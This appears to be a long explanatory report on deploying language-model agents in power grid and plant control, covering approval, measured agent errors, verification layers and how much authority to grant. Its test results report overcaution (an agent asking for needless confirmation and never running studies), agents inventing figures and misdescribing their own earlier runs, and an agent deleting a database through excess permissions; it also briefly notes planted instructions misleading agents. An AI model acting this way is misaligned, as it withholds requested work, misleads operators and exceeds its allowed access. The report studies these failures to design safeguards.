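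A language model can also confuse data with instructions, because both reach it as one sequence of tokens. A PLC treats a reading of 2.9 from a level sensor as a level, and no value on that input can instruct it to open a different valve. An agent searching maintenance records may find a note from last March that reads "Open S14 before starting work" and carry it out. Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe such text as a new control channel, which raises the question of where an order came from. Attackers can plant such text, but an out-of-date note is enough to cause an error.

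When an operator asks why the agent opened S14, the model generates the explanation as it generates any other text. It may cite low voltage when the note was the deciding reason. An engineer can test the explanation by rerunning the case with a normal voltage. If the agent still opens S14, low voltage was not the deciding reason. A digital relay, by contrast, typically records the currents it measured and the setting they exceeded, so an engineer can recalculate the decision.

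### Whether an owner can freeze an agent

*A-CPES* argues that existing approval methods suit systems that engineers can keep unchanged after testing. For an optimisation solver, engineers approve a set of limits and a goal. For a predictive controller, which repeatedly simulates a process a short way ahead to choose its next settings, they approve a model and a cost function. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, usually in a simulator), they approve a list of actions and the fixed weights that training produced. Engineers can review and test each of these, then seal the version so that the equipment runs what they tested.

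Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour can change after its owner has approved it, because it depends on what the agent has just read, what it remembers, which tools it can call and which other agents it delegates to. Present rules authorise individual actions, such as a switching order or a new setting, whereas an agent receives a goal and chooses the actions itself. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so its argument depends on its premises.

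The claim that engineers can test frozen objects exhaustively is too strong. A controller with 40 on/off inputs has about 1.1 trillion input combinations, and trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take 35 years. A trained policy that reads continuous measurements has even more. Engineers accept untested cases in a controller because they can work out its behavior from the program, as with the relay formula. They cannot do this from the billions of weights in a language model or from a large trained policy, so the line that *A-CPES* draws between trained policies and agents is less sharp than the paper suggests.

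A programmable logic controller (PLC) reads a fixed list of numbers and states, while a language-model agent chooses much of what it reads, and a lot of that is free text. An owner can make the agent easier to test by restricting its input to a standard form with fixed fields, but the agent then can't read the unusual documents that were one reason to use a language model.

The other three sources of change, which are memory, tools and delegation, are mostly up to the developer. Memory causes trouble if it lasts from one incident to the next. If operators dismiss a nuisance alarm thirty times over a winter, an agent that learns from them may stop reporting it without anyone approving the change. The developer can erase the memory after every incident, fix the list of tools and forbid delegation. Even a fixed tool can return different results when someone updates the database behind it.

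If an owner does all of this and also fixes the model version, prompt, document collection and temperature, the owner regains version control and much of the ability to replay a case. Staff can rerun last month's incidents after every change, and can investigate an error by running the same inputs again. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, this lasts only as long as the supplier keeps that version available. Even if it runs on the owner's computers, engineers have no short rule for predicting its response to a new alarm, so their evidence about new situations still has to come from a sample of tests.

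Zhang, Sun and colleagues would object that such an agent is of little use. They divide an agent's work into seven parts, from interpreting the goal to remembering the result, and argue that each part depends on the others: "Incomplete agentic is ineffective agentic". CAISO's outage agents are evidence against this, because their vendor says they speed up reviews without executing anything.

The paper's concern about changed limits is harder to answer. When no plan satisfies every limit, an agent may relax one and solve the easier problem. A later check may miss the violation because it uses the relaxed limit. A trained policy with a fixed list of actions can violate a limit but cannot rewrite it, so a later check can still detect the violation. *A-CPES* proposes that the owner approve in advance which problems the agent may pose, which limits it may relax and how far conditions may move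 on the way to a solution. Engineers could freeze and review that list even if they could not predict the agent's choices within it.

### A language model and a PID controller run the same heaters

Many industrial loops use PID control (proportional–integral–derivative). The controller measures the error e, the difference between the desired value and the measured one, and sets its output u to

u = Kₚ × e + Kᵢ × ∫e dt + K_d × de/dt

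The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. An engineer chooses the three constants K.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, compared this method with a language model. They tested it on a pair of small electronic heaters in a laboratory, though they present the work as a step towards autonomous chemical plants. The controller had to hold the average temperature of the two heaters at a target while a fan cooled one of them. The model proposed a power between 0 and 0.3 watts for each heater. Other agents checked whether the proposal was within the power limits and would bring the average closer to the target, and they returned rejected proposals with the reason. After a fixed number of attempts, the system applied the best available proposal.

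GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, controlled the heaters without anyone tuning it for them, but its average error was larger than PID's. On the real heaters, the error was 1.03 with GPT-3.5 and 0.76 with PID, a difference of about 35%. Those results were hard to reproduce, so Vyas and Mercangöz also built a simulated copy, where GPT-3.5's error was 0.62, nearly three times PID's 0.21. Every other model they tried did worse than 0.62, including the newer GPT-4o at 0.82. These differences are large for performance that Vyas and Mercangöz describe as similar to PID's.

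The slow answers also caused errors. On the real heaters, the model took an average of 34 seconds to answer, and up to 73. Meanwhile the heaters kept running on the previous command, so the model's temperature readings were out of date by the time it answered, and more of its proposals were rejected. The simulation avoided this by pausing the heaters while the model worked, which no plant can do.

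The model also made mistakes in physics. It sometimes gave both heaters equal power even though one was already hotter. In another case it left out the heat lost to the room, the Q_out term in the heat balance given earlier. It calculated that a heater receiving 0.291 watts for 30 seconds gained 8.73 joules, which would warm it by about 4.4°C. With the paper's figures, a heater at 32°C loses about 0.23 watts, so the real rise would be less than 1°C. In a third case, the model calculated a changing temperature in a single step instead of many short ones.

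Vyas and Mercangöz also tested planning on random diagrams of up to 25 states, in which the model had to find a permitted route from a faulty state to normal operation. GPT-4o and its smaller version always found one within five retries. A much smaller Llama model solved 30% of the largest diagrams, and most of its retries repeated a route that the software had already rejected, despite instructions to avoid such routes.

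OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which would probably make fewer mistakes in physics, but the tests would still use tasks that conventional methods already do well. PID holds a temperature well, and a standard search algorithm finds the shortest route through such a diagram every time. Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that PID remains the best choice for fast loops and see language models mainly as supervisors or advisers. The heater test shows that a language model can do a rule-based controller's job, though less well, but an owner would want an agent for jobs that such controllers cannot do.

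### How often protection operates wrongly

Rule-based automation also makes mistakes, and grid organisations in North America count them. A misoperation is a case in which protection fails to trip, trips too slowly or trips when it should not. In ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025), the annual rate is the number of misoperations as a percentage of all protection system operations. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations among 19,370 operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%. The rate was between 6.3% and 6.7% in each of the previous four years.

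On the Texas grid, the misoperation rate rose from 4.6% in 2024 to 6.0% in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) gives a rate of 4.3% for the western grid in the last quarter of 2025, with 53 misoperations.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* reports that unnecessary trips are by far the largest category of misoperation, so a rate of 5.6% does not mean that a relay fails on one fault in eighteen. The rate also leaves out the enormous number of times relays correctly did nothing. Only six of WECC's 53 cases were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, or about 0.5% of that quarter's operations. WECC treats these as more severe because the fault stays on the system until more distant equipment clears it. Unnecessary trips can also be serious,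 since they remove equipment the rest of the grid may need, and misoperations have worsened most cascading blackouts.

These rates cannot be compared directly with an agent's error rate on test tasks, because the two count different things. NERC found that incorrect settings and failed relays were the most common causes. In WECC's quarter, 17 cases came from incorrect settings and 10 from mistakes that staff left after working on the equipment. A rule can therefore be wrong even after it has been approved and frozen, and the relay will repeat the error until someone finds it. An engineer can then usually correct the error by changing a specific setting, and can test whether the relay now works as intended. A developer who rewrites an agent's prompt after an error has less assurance, because the new wording may also change other decisions.

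### Situations nobody wrote a rule for

A relay can work exactly as its designer intended and still do harm if the grid has changed, as happened with the scheme that tripped generators in Mexico during the 2011 blackout. Newer equipment has caused similar problems. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose response to a disturbance depends on their programming. Because nobody configured them to support the grid, some inverters cut their output or disconnect when voltage or frequency varies (Federal Register notice, 2026), which removes power when the grid most needs it.

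Data centres have caused the reverse problem. In Virginia, a failed lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line led data centres to drop about 1,500 MW of demand at once, according to Texas RE. The event caused no significant operating problem, but grids had not previously lost so much load at once in response to a fault. Two such drops exceeded 1,000 MW in 2025, according to NERC's latest assessment, as reported by the American Public Power Association (2026).

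The case for response agents is strongest for rare events, because a fixed scheme covers only the events on its list and operators have little practice with the rare ones. An agent can read a procedure, an outage plan, a weather forecast and an engineer's note together, and propose a response that nobody scripted. After an event like the one in Virginia, relays and generator controls would handle the first seconds. Over the next half hour, an agent might establish which sites had disconnected and when each was due to reconnect, then use a solver to test whether the grid could handle them all reconnecting at once. This would help control-room staff even if the agent had no authority to send commands.

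This is still mostly an argument from what language models can do in general. To support it, a developer would have to test the agent on events that neither its examples nor its instructions cover, and compare it with experienced operators using their present tools. The comparison would have to count harmful proposals as well as successful ones, since an operator who does nothing unusual may do better than an agent with a plausible but wrong idea. The tests would also have to show that the agent stops and calls someone when its information is inconsistent. An agent may handle a new event no better than the scheme that failed, particularly if its solver uses a network model in which data centres never disconnect.

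Zhang, Sun and colleagues point out that an agent earns its authority through work in normal conditions but has to justify it in rare ones. They would give an agent more authority only on the basis of its results in rare conditions, however many hours it has run. An agent that has correctly handled a thousand ordinary feeder alarms has mostly shown that it can do work a fixed script might have handled.

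## The errors that have been measured in tests

Researchers have measured the errors language-model agents make on grid and security tasks, but only on simulated networks and recorded attack logs. The results show which errors occur and which remedies help, but do not give an error rate for a real control room.

The errors fall into five types, and each needs a different remedy. The harms in the last column are illustrative.

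| Type of error | What goes wrong | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quantity | The agent states a number that no measurement or calculation supplied | A planner approves more load than the network can carry |
| Assumed input | The agent fills a gap in a request with a guess and carries on | A correct calculation leads to a command for the wrong bus |
| False-safe conclusion | The agent reports an operating condition as secure when it is not | Operators take no precautions before the next fault |
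| Passed-on error | One agent treats another agent's wrong output as a fact | A battery discharges when it should charge |
| Wrong response step | The agent proposes a step that does not help, or makes matters worse | An intruder keeps access, or operators lose sight of the process |

One mistake can belong to two types. If an agent invents a capacity figure and uses it to declare a connection secure, the error is both an invented figure and a false-safe conclusion. Instructions planted in documents or tickets can also mislead an agent, so an owner should never treat such text as authority to act.

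### Invented quantities and assumed inputs

An agent with a working solver can still answer without using it. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that assesses requests to connect new power plants or large loads to a grid. This is planning work and involves no live commands. (Grid-Mind is a different system from Argonne's GridMind.) One of the agent's eleven tools finds the most power that a bus can accept. It runs a full connection study at the midpoint of a range, keeps the half that contains the limit, and repeats until the range is no wider than 1 MW. From a starting range of 0 to 500 MW, this takes eight or nine studies.

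In one case, a user asked for the maximum load at bus 14 of a standard 118-bus network. The model, DeepSeek-R1, answered about 127 MW without calling the tool. This was about 33 times the verified limit of 3.9 MW, although 127 MW is a believable size for a large load.

Shamseldein added three layers of defence:

1. The standing instructions forbid the model to state specific values for grid equipment unless a tool produced them in the current conversation or they are well-known standards. The model may still ignore the instructions.
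2. Ordinary software looks for questions about capacity before the model receives them and sends them straight to the search tool. The model cannot bypass this step, but the step covers only questions that the software recognises.
3. After the model has answered, a scanner looks for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If no analysis tool ran during that turn, the scanner adds a warning to the answer.

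The scanner does not trace each number to its source, so if the agent runs one real calculation and then invents a second figure, the answer gets no warning. The scanner can also miss a number in unusual wording, such as "a bit over a hundred megawatts".

Shamseldein tested the second and third layers by switching them off. DeepSeek-V3 received eight capacity questions and two others, and DeepSeek-R1 received eight capacity questions. Both models called the search tool for every capacity question even without the two layers, and the scanner found no invented numbers in any condition. The layers therefore caught nothing in this test. It is also too small to rule out frequent errors. A model that invents a number 31% of the time would still answer eight independent questions correctly about once in twenty attempts:

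(1 − 0.31)⁸ ≈ 0.05

The measured benefit was a drop in DeepSeek-R1's average response time from 94 seconds to 28 with both layers on. The better argument for the second layer is that its design doesn't let the model choose whether to calculate. An owner could apply the same rule to any quantity that a trusted tool can compute.

In 15 test requests, the user left out the bus number, the amount of power or the type of connection, and the agent should have asked for it. With DeepSeek-V3, the agent handled only 2 correctly, and its typical mistake was to run the study with assumed values. Shamseldein then added a software check that asks for missing details before the model can start, and the agent handled all 15 correctly.

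The agent also became too cautious. It chose the right tool for 84% of the 50 requests, but for only 5 of the 8 in which the user had supplied every detail of a new load. Most of its errors on complete requests came from asking for unnecessary confirmation. GPT-4o asked for further confirmation on all eight and never ran a study. During an incident, an unnecessary question delays the response, although it is usually safer than a guess.

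Two other errors are harder to notice. When users asked about earlier results, the agent sometimes made up details of limit violations instead of looking up the stored ones. It also described its own earlier runs from the same conversation as "historical studies", which made one calculation look like independent confirmation of another.

These results all come from a single author's preprint, which was under review when it appeared. Shamseldein does not report how often the 127 MW error occurred, and the models are old by 2026 standards. Newer models may call their tools more reliably, but an owner would need to test them on far more than eight questions to establish that.

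### False-safe conclusions

Someone who doubts an invented number can check it by running the calculation, but a dangerous case that the agent never examined is harder to find because it does not appear in the agent's report.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) defines a false-safe conclusion as an unsupported claim that a case is secure when it is unsafe. It includes a test based on double outages, in which two branches (lines or transformers) are out of service together. The simulated network has 39 buses and 46 branches, which gives 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs.

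The agent may run the exact calculation for only 80 pairs. It then submits a list of up to 20 pairs that it judges to be the worst. A separate program calculates all 1,035 pairs and scores the list, and the agent never sees those results. This prevents a well-written report from earning credit for pairs that the agent did not check. Mylonas and colleagues repeated the test on eight versions of the network with different loads and generator outputs.

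Two quick rankings help the agent choose its 80 pairs. The first starts with the pairs whose branches carry the most power relative to their ratings before the outage. The second uses line outage distribution factors to estimate where the power will go after the outage. Each factor is the share of an opened line's power that moves to another line. In the earlier example of three parallel lines, each remaining line takes half of the first line's power, so both factors are 0.5.

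The table gives averages for the main language models and scripts. The third column shows how many of the 20 truly worst cases the agent both checked and reported. The last column compares the worst case it checked with the worst case that exists.

| Agent | Pairs checked | Worst 20 checked and reported | Severity of worst case checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script: ranking by load before the outage | 80 | 10.4 | 100% of the true worst |
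| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 6.0 | 96% |
| Script: mixture of rankings | 80 | 4.5 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 1.6 | 90% |
| Script: random choice | 80 | 1.6 | 93% |
| Command-R, 35 billion parameters | 19 | 0.4 | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12 billion parameters | 28 | 0.3 | 83% |

GPT-5.5 was the best of the four language models, but a script with one simple rule found far more of the dangerous cases. GPT-5.5's results also varied widely between versions of the network. Qwen3.5 scored exactly the same as a script that checks the top of the second ranking, so it probably did the same. It found no more of the worst cases than random choice did.

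The two weakest models failed for different reasons. Command-R checked an average of 2.6 of the worst 20 cases, but it submitted a report in only one of its eight runs. Mistral-Nemo always submitted a report, but it used only about a third of its allowance and asked for some checks twice. None of the four models tried to reduce the overloads, although they had a tool for adjusting the generators. A script that used the tool cut the average severity of the worst 20 cases by 7.7%.

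Mylonas and colleagues also define a false-safe rate:

false-safe rate = dangerous cases missing from the checked and reported list / all dangerous cases

The paper does not publish the false-safe rate for each model, and the rate needs careful reading. The test counts the most severe 5% of pairs as dangerous, which is 52 pairs, but the agent can report only 20. Even a perfect agent would therefore miss 32 of the 52, a false-safe rate of 62%. GPT-5.5's average rate must lie between 62% and 88%, depending on how many of the other pairs it reported were among the 52. The rate therefore measures how many of the dangerous pairs a short list leaves out. To find out how often an agent wrongly declares a grid secure, a tester would have to ask it whether each condition is secure and count the wrong answers.

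The test's simplified calculation covers overloaded lines and parts of the network that become cut off, but it leaves out voltage, so the scores would not reflect a voltage collapse like the one in the Southwest in 2011. The limit of 80 checks is also artificial for a network this small, because a computer can easily calculate all 1,035 cases, and an owner should have it do so. The limit makes more sense for a network of 10,000 branches, which has about 50 million pairs. Mylonas and colleagues present the results as a pilot, not as a final ranking of models.

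### Errors passed between agents

Some designs divide the work among several agents, each treating the others' outputs as measurements. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a chain of three agents on a rural feeder with 97 medium-voltage buses. Every 15 minutes, a forecaster predicts the load and renewable output at each bus, and an estimator works out the voltages. A dispatcher then sets the batteries and decides how much wind and solar output to cut back (curtailment).

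Only the dispatcher is a language model. Bahi and Masrur trained it from scratch to imitate an optimisation program, using a vocabulary of 31 symbols. It has 0.83 million parameters, compared with 14 billion for the incident-response models described below. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often a large model makes mistakes, but it can still show what happens to an error after it enters the chain.

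Bahi and Masrur call an output a hallucination if it differs from the true value by more than a set tolerance, such as 0.01 pu for a voltage. The term also covers an action that breaks a limit when a safe action was available, an explanation that contradicts the action, and a message that software cannot read. They sort hallucinations into eight types. The first six alter individual values in a message, and they include:

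- a made-up value;
- a unit or scale slip, such as 2 MW in place of 0.2 MW;
- a reversed sign, which turns charging a battery into discharging it;
- a stale value, repeated from an hour or a day earlier;
- a swap, in which two buses or two zones receive each other's values.

The seventh type is a slow drift away from the true value. The eighth is an unfaithful explanation, in which the dispatcher states a maximum voltage or total curtailment that its own action would not produce.

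Bahi and Masrur inserted about 126 such errors into the agents' messages in each of three runs of 16 simulated days. The worst incident began with a unit or scale error in the dispatcher's message. It raised the highest voltage to 1.067 pu and put seven buses above the 1.05 pu limit. Every measurement was correct, and no agent reported an error.

Bahi and Masrur inserted 257 errors into the forecaster or estimator, which come before the dispatcher in the chain, and only 3 (about 1.2%) led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the dispatcher's messages. On this feeder, checking the final command would have prevented more harm than checking the forecasts, although another chain might pass on more of its errors.

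The agents also made mistakes that nobody had inserted. Over 52 test days, or about 5,000 steps, the dispatcher's message contained an error in 0.38% of steps. Nearly all of these errors misstated the total curtailment, and about one step had an unsafe action. The forecaster's load values were outside the tolerance 0.46% of the time. Each of its messages covers many buses, so 17.3% of the messages contained at least one such value.

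GridAnchor itself is a verification layer between the agents and the equipment. It compares the agents' values with the measurements and with a simplified model of the feeder, and a small neural network scores the mismatches. If no score is suspicious, the dispatcher's action goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, the software replaces the suspect values and runs the later agents again. If the dispatcher's new message is still suspect, the software calculates a repair. It looks for the action u closest to the proposed action u_D that keeps every predicted voltage v within limits:

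minimise (u − u_D)ᵀ W (u − u_D), subject to 0.95 + m ≤ v ≤ 1.05 − m

W sets the weight of each kind of change. The margin m, 0.0067 pu, allows for errors in the voltage estimate, so the repair targets a voltage of at most 1.0433 pu. With GridAnchor, the step that had reached 1.067 pu ended at 1.043 pu.

The next table compares GridAnchor with some of the alternatives over the 16 days. The middle column counts every bus at every step.

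| Protection | Voltages outside limits | Energy curtailed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700% | 30.1 MWh |
| GridAnchor | 0% | 32.7 MWh |
| Power-flow check, with the same repair method | 0.0002% | 32.2 MWh |
| Repair calculation on every action, no detection | 0% | 50.0 MWh |
| Optimiser that knows the true state | 0% | 30.0 MWh |

The layer removed every voltage violation and curtailed 8.9% more energy than the ideal optimiser. The power-flow check, which recalculates the network with the proposed action, did nearly as well, but the difference is too small to be meaningful over 16 days. These results support checking and repairing an agent's actions but give an owner little reason to prefer GridAnchor's neural network to a simpler check. The margin mattered more than the choice of check, as 0.0141% of voltages went outside the limits when Bahi and Masrur removed it in one run.

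GridAnchor was worse at detecting errors than at preventing their effects. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 1% of good messages, it caught 81% of the bad ones. On a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.44 for slow drifts and 0.22 for stale messages. A complete message from an hour ago is internally consistent and often close to present conditions, so there is little mismatch for the layer to detect. The layer also flagged 27% of the forecaster's own load errors. Wrong data can mislead a check as well as an agent. Trials with Claude models on voltage requests, discussed later, also bear on this problem.

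Bahi and Masrur ran all their tests in simulation and judged the results with the same feeder model. They warn that the layer needs recalibration on recent, error-free records after any change to the network, agents or meters. A utility that reconfigures its feeders every week would have to recalibrate often.

### Wrong incident-response steps

No solver can predict the effects of a containment step, so researchers have tried using the language model itself to predict them. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, NDSS security symposium, February 2026) describes a three-step method that does this with a 14-billion-parameter model.

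The first step is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. Hammar and colleagues used 68,000 examples of incidents with suitable responses. They prepared 500 from attacks on their own test network and used two larger language models to generate the rest. The second step is retrieval, in which software takes details such as vulnerability numbers from the security logs, looks up current information about them and adds it to the model's input.

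In the third step, lookahead planning, the model proposes three actions. For each action, it simulates three possible paths to full recovery, and the software picks the action whose paths are shortest on average. Recovery is complete when responders have contained the attack, determined its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, closed the weakness and restored service.

Hammar and colleagues support the method with a proof, which depends on a narrow definition of hallucination. Let J(s) be the expected time to recover from state s, and let s′ be the state after an action. The action is a hallucination if

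J(s) − E[J(s′)] = 0

where E is the average over possible outcomes. In other words, a hallucinated action makes no progress. An action that wipes the wrong server lengthens the recovery, so the difference is negative and the action does not meet the definition. The proof then treats all other actions as useful. It therefore deals with wasted steps and gives no guarantee against harmful ones.

The first part of the proof shows that the software will pick a useful action if at least one of the candidates is useful and

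δ > 2η × J_max × (K_max + 1)

Here δ is the smallest improvement from any useful action, and η measures the error in the model's predictions, from 0 (perfect) to 2. J_max is the longest expected recovery time, and K_max is the longest the model predicts. If both are six steps and every useful action saves at least one step, η must be below 1/84, or about 0.012, for the guarantee to apply. A model that gives the correct next state a probability of 98% has an η of about 0.04, which is too high. The proof also requires enough simulated runs to give a reliable average, and the main experiments used three.

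The second part concerns the chance that every candidate is useless. A tester checks L sample actions and records the share that are useless. The probability that the true share is higher than this by ε or more is at most

e^(−2ε²L)

With 30 samples and 99% confidence, the margin of error ε is about 0.28. If 10% of the samples were useless, the true share could be as high as 38%. The chance that three independent candidates are all useless would then be at most 0.38³, or about 5%, and more candidates would lower it.

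But the candidates may not be independent, because the same model produces them from the same logs. If it misreads the logs, all three may be wrong. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. If a model produces only useless actions for one incident in ten and good ones for the rest, the risk that no candidate is useful remains 10%, however many it proposes.

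Hammar and colleagues tested the method on logs from 25 incidents in four public collections. They measured recovery time in action steps, counting a normal action as one and an action with unnecessary parts as two.

| Model | Recovery time (units) | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model with planning | 13.46 | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 | 11.1% | 3.3% |
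| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 12.3% | 4.2% |

The paper's main claim is that recovery was up to 22% shorter than with three comparison models. The 22% is the gain over o3, the slowest of the three, and the gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17%. Fine-tuning contributed most, since recovery took 25.68 units without it, compared with 20.87 without planning and 14.68 without retrieval. The comparison models date from 2025, so the advantage over current models may be smaller.

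These results apply to office computers and servers. In one example, the response plan for a ransomware attack is to disconnect the infected server, copy its disk as evidence, wipe it, upgrade every server from Windows XP and restore the data from a backup. That is reasonable for an office, but in a plant it could cause the loss of view described earlier, and the control software might not run on a newer version of Windows. The measured recovery time includes no penalty for lost production or loss of view, though a plant owner could add one to the method. Hammar and colleagues say that critical decisions still need human oversight.

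Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, extend this approach to an agent that handles the whole response, from reading the logs to producing the actions. The agent also uses a 14-billion-parameter model. It predicts the state of the recovery and which security alerts will come next. If the real alerts are very different from these predictions, a larger model, GPT-5.2, generates another possible explanation of the attack, and the agent plans again.

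This lets the agent discover that it has misunderstood the attack, which the earlier method could not do. On a scale where 1 is perfect, however, its alert predictions scored only 0.57 for normal activity, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the four most common attack patterns. Removing the replanning feature made little difference to recovery times, possibly because most test incidents needed only about five actions.

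Gao and colleagues report recovery up to 23% faster with their agent than with larger general models, again measured in action steps. GPT-5.2 judged which steps were unnecessary, and each of those added an extra unit. A plan that never reached full recovery counted as 20 units. The judgements were not confirmed by a person or on a working network. GPT-5.2 had also supplied the agent's corrections, so its judgements may have been biased towards plans that followed its own suggestions. All the models had similar failure rates, so the agent's plans were more efficient but not noticeably more likely to succeed. The study does not independently confirm the earlier one, because it used the same four log collections and the two share an author.

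The agent's simulation also leaves out setbacks. It records each stage of recovery as complete or incomplete, and under its instructions a completed stage can't become incomplete again. If the agent restores a server from an infected backup, the attack may start to spread again, but the simulation would still show it as contained. The agent predicted the recovery state exactly in 98% of test cases, but the test could not include such setbacks.

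The agent was also slow, taking an average of 20 minutes on one data-centre processor to produce a plan of five actions. The claimed 23% does not include that time. Hammar and colleagues point out that ransomware can spread through a network within a few minutes. A person or a fixed playbook would therefore have to take the first containment step before the agent had finished its plan.

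## Deciding which tasks and powers to give an agent

An owner cannot completely prevent a response agent from inventing numbers or misreading incidents, but can decide which of its mistakes can affect equipment. The owner should decide this separately for each command, because an agent that writes useful alarm summaries may still operate valves dangerously.

### A procedure in five steps

1. State the task in one sentence, with a result that someone can measure. "Use AI in the control room" is too vague to assess. "Within five minutes of a feeder alarm, give the operator a switching plan that restores the voltage" can be tested.
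2. Ask whether a conventional tool would do the task well enough.
3. List every command the task needs, and every other command that the agent's login would permit.
4. Rate each command by its worst consequence, whether staff could undo it in time, how long they have to decide, and how many customers or machines it affects.
5. Assign each command one of the five degrees of authority: read, advise, prepare a command, act after approval, or act alone.

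CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before turning to AI. Their joint guidance of 3 December 2025 includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The system's targets are to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to raise equipment effectiveness by 10%. False alarms must be rare, and data collection may use no more than 80% of the network's capacity.

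That format is worth copying, but the example covers harm poorly. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. It sets no limit on missed faults, which would usually cost far more than early replacement. It also doesn't compare the AI system with an ordinary tool such as a vibration alarm, although the agencies recommend such comparisons.

Conventional tools often outperform language models. In the tests described earlier, a PID controller held temperatures closer to target than a language model did, and a one-rule script found more of the dangerous double outages than GPT-5.5 did. An agent is easier to justify when the task involves free text, such as outage notes, that a fixed program cannot interpret.

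The third step covers everything the agent's login permits because an agent can misuse any permission it has, as the deletion of the PocketOS database showed. Suppose an agent needs to operate two switches, and the easiest way to connect it is through an operator's account that controls four hundred. The owner should create an account limited to those two switches. If the control system does not allow this, the owner should rate the agent by the most dangerous command the operator's account permits.

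In the fourth step, the owner should assume the equipment is in its worst realistic condition. For the three-line network described earlier, that is a day when the lines carry 200 MW, not a quiet day at 120 MW. "Undo" has to mean reversing the effect before it does harm. An operator can close a valve again in seconds, but that doesn't recover the chemical already in the tank.

Adding up or averaging the ratings can make a dangerous task look safer than a routine one. Suppose an owner scores each factor from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe). Raising the pressure at which a reactor's safety system acts might score 5 for consequence, because it could burst a vessel, and 1 for everything else, because it affects one machine, isn't urgent, and can be reversed by an engineer in a second. The average is 2. Moving forty houses to a neighbouring feeder, a routine switching job, might score 2, 2, 3 and 2, which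 averages 2.25 and so ranks as riskier than the reactor change.

It is better to let the most serious rating set a ceiling:

- If a command changes or bypasses a protective relay, a safety instrumented system or a safety limit, the agent may only read.
- If a command could injure someone, cut off supply over a wide area or do harm before staff can undo it, the agent may prepare it, but an operator sends it.
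- If the harm would stay within listed equipment and staff could undo it in time, the agent may act after approval.
- If the worst result is an inconvenience that staff can put right later, the agent may act alone.

When there is too little time for a person to decide, the owner should use a relay, a fixed scheme or a scripted playbook. A short deadline is not a reason to give the agent more authority, because the agent may also be too slow.

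### Five commands rated

The ratings below are illustrative. Another grid or plant could reach different ones.

| Command | Worst consequence | Can staff undo it in time? | Time to decide | Affected | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise grid alarms | Operator overlooks a serious alarm | Yes, if the full list stays on screen | Minutes | Depends on the alarm | Read |
| Propose redispatch | Next line failure causes a blackout | Usually, within minutes to an hour | Minutes to hours | A town or region | Prepare a command |
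| Open one of three lines to a town | Remaining lines trip | Not reliably | Minutes to days | A town or region | Prepare a command |
| Isolate the controller of a water-tower pump | Tower overflows or runs dry | Usually, within hours | Minutes | One town's water | Act after approval |
| Raise a reactor's pressure limit | Vessel bursts | Only if someone notices | Days or longer | Everyone near the vessel | Read |

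Summarising alarms does not change any equipment, but a busy operator may rely on the summary. Control rooms already have software that sorts alarms by fixed priorities. An agent could also link, for example, six alarms to a maintenance note that explains them. The owner should keep the original list on screen and send the highest-priority alarms straight to the operator, so that they still reach the operator if the agent leaves them out.

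Redispatch means changing how much power particular generators produce, usually to relieve a line that is overloaded or would be after another failure. An optimal-power-flow program already calculates these changes. The agent would contribute by detecting, for instance, that a generator listed as available has a note restricting its output.

When the lines in the three-line network carry 200 MW, the agent should propose that the town's generators produce 40 MW more, which reduces the flow to 160 MW. If the agent reverses the sign and the generators produce 40 MW less, the flow rises to 240 MW, with 120 MW on the first line and 60 MW on each of the others. No line exceeds its rating, so no overload alarm sounds. But if the first line then fails, the other two will each carry 120 MW, or 150% of their ratings. An operator who sees only the present flows would find nothing wrong with the reversed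 proposal, so the agent should submit its proposal with a contingency analysis from the solver.

An agent has little reason to open a line without an operator's approval. If the line has a fault, its relay has already opened it. The other common reasons to open a line are planned work and rerouting power, which usually leave an operator at least a few minutes to decide. Opening a line is also harder to reverse than it looks, as operators found during the 2011 Southwest blackout. An agent could be given more authority over a switch at the end of a street, where thirty houses lie beyond it and have a tested alternative supply.

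A device's rating depends partly on the process it controls. Suppose that isolating the water-tower controller stops the pump when the tower holds 400 cubic metres and the town uses 100 an hour. Staff then have about four hours to restore pumping before the taps run dry. A controller for a reactor's cooling water would have a lower limit on what the agent may do, because the reactor could overheat within minutes. In both cases the person who approves the isolation should know the process, and a security analyst usually does not.

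A wrong safety limit can stay in place for months with no effect until conditions arise in which the equipment depends on it. The mistaken transformer relay setting in the 2011 blackout was an error of this kind. Such an error takes seconds to reverse once someone finds it, so an agent could usefully compare relay settings with the approved list and report differences. Engineers should make any changes through their normal review, particularly during an upset, when people may be tempted to raise a limit to silence an alarm.

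Ratings for single commands may not reflect the combined effect of many. If an agent issues twenty switching commands that each disconnect 50 customers, it disconnects 1,000 customers without exceeding a limit of 50 per command. The owner can prevent this by also limiting how many customers or machines the agent may affect in total in an hour before it must stop and call someone.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

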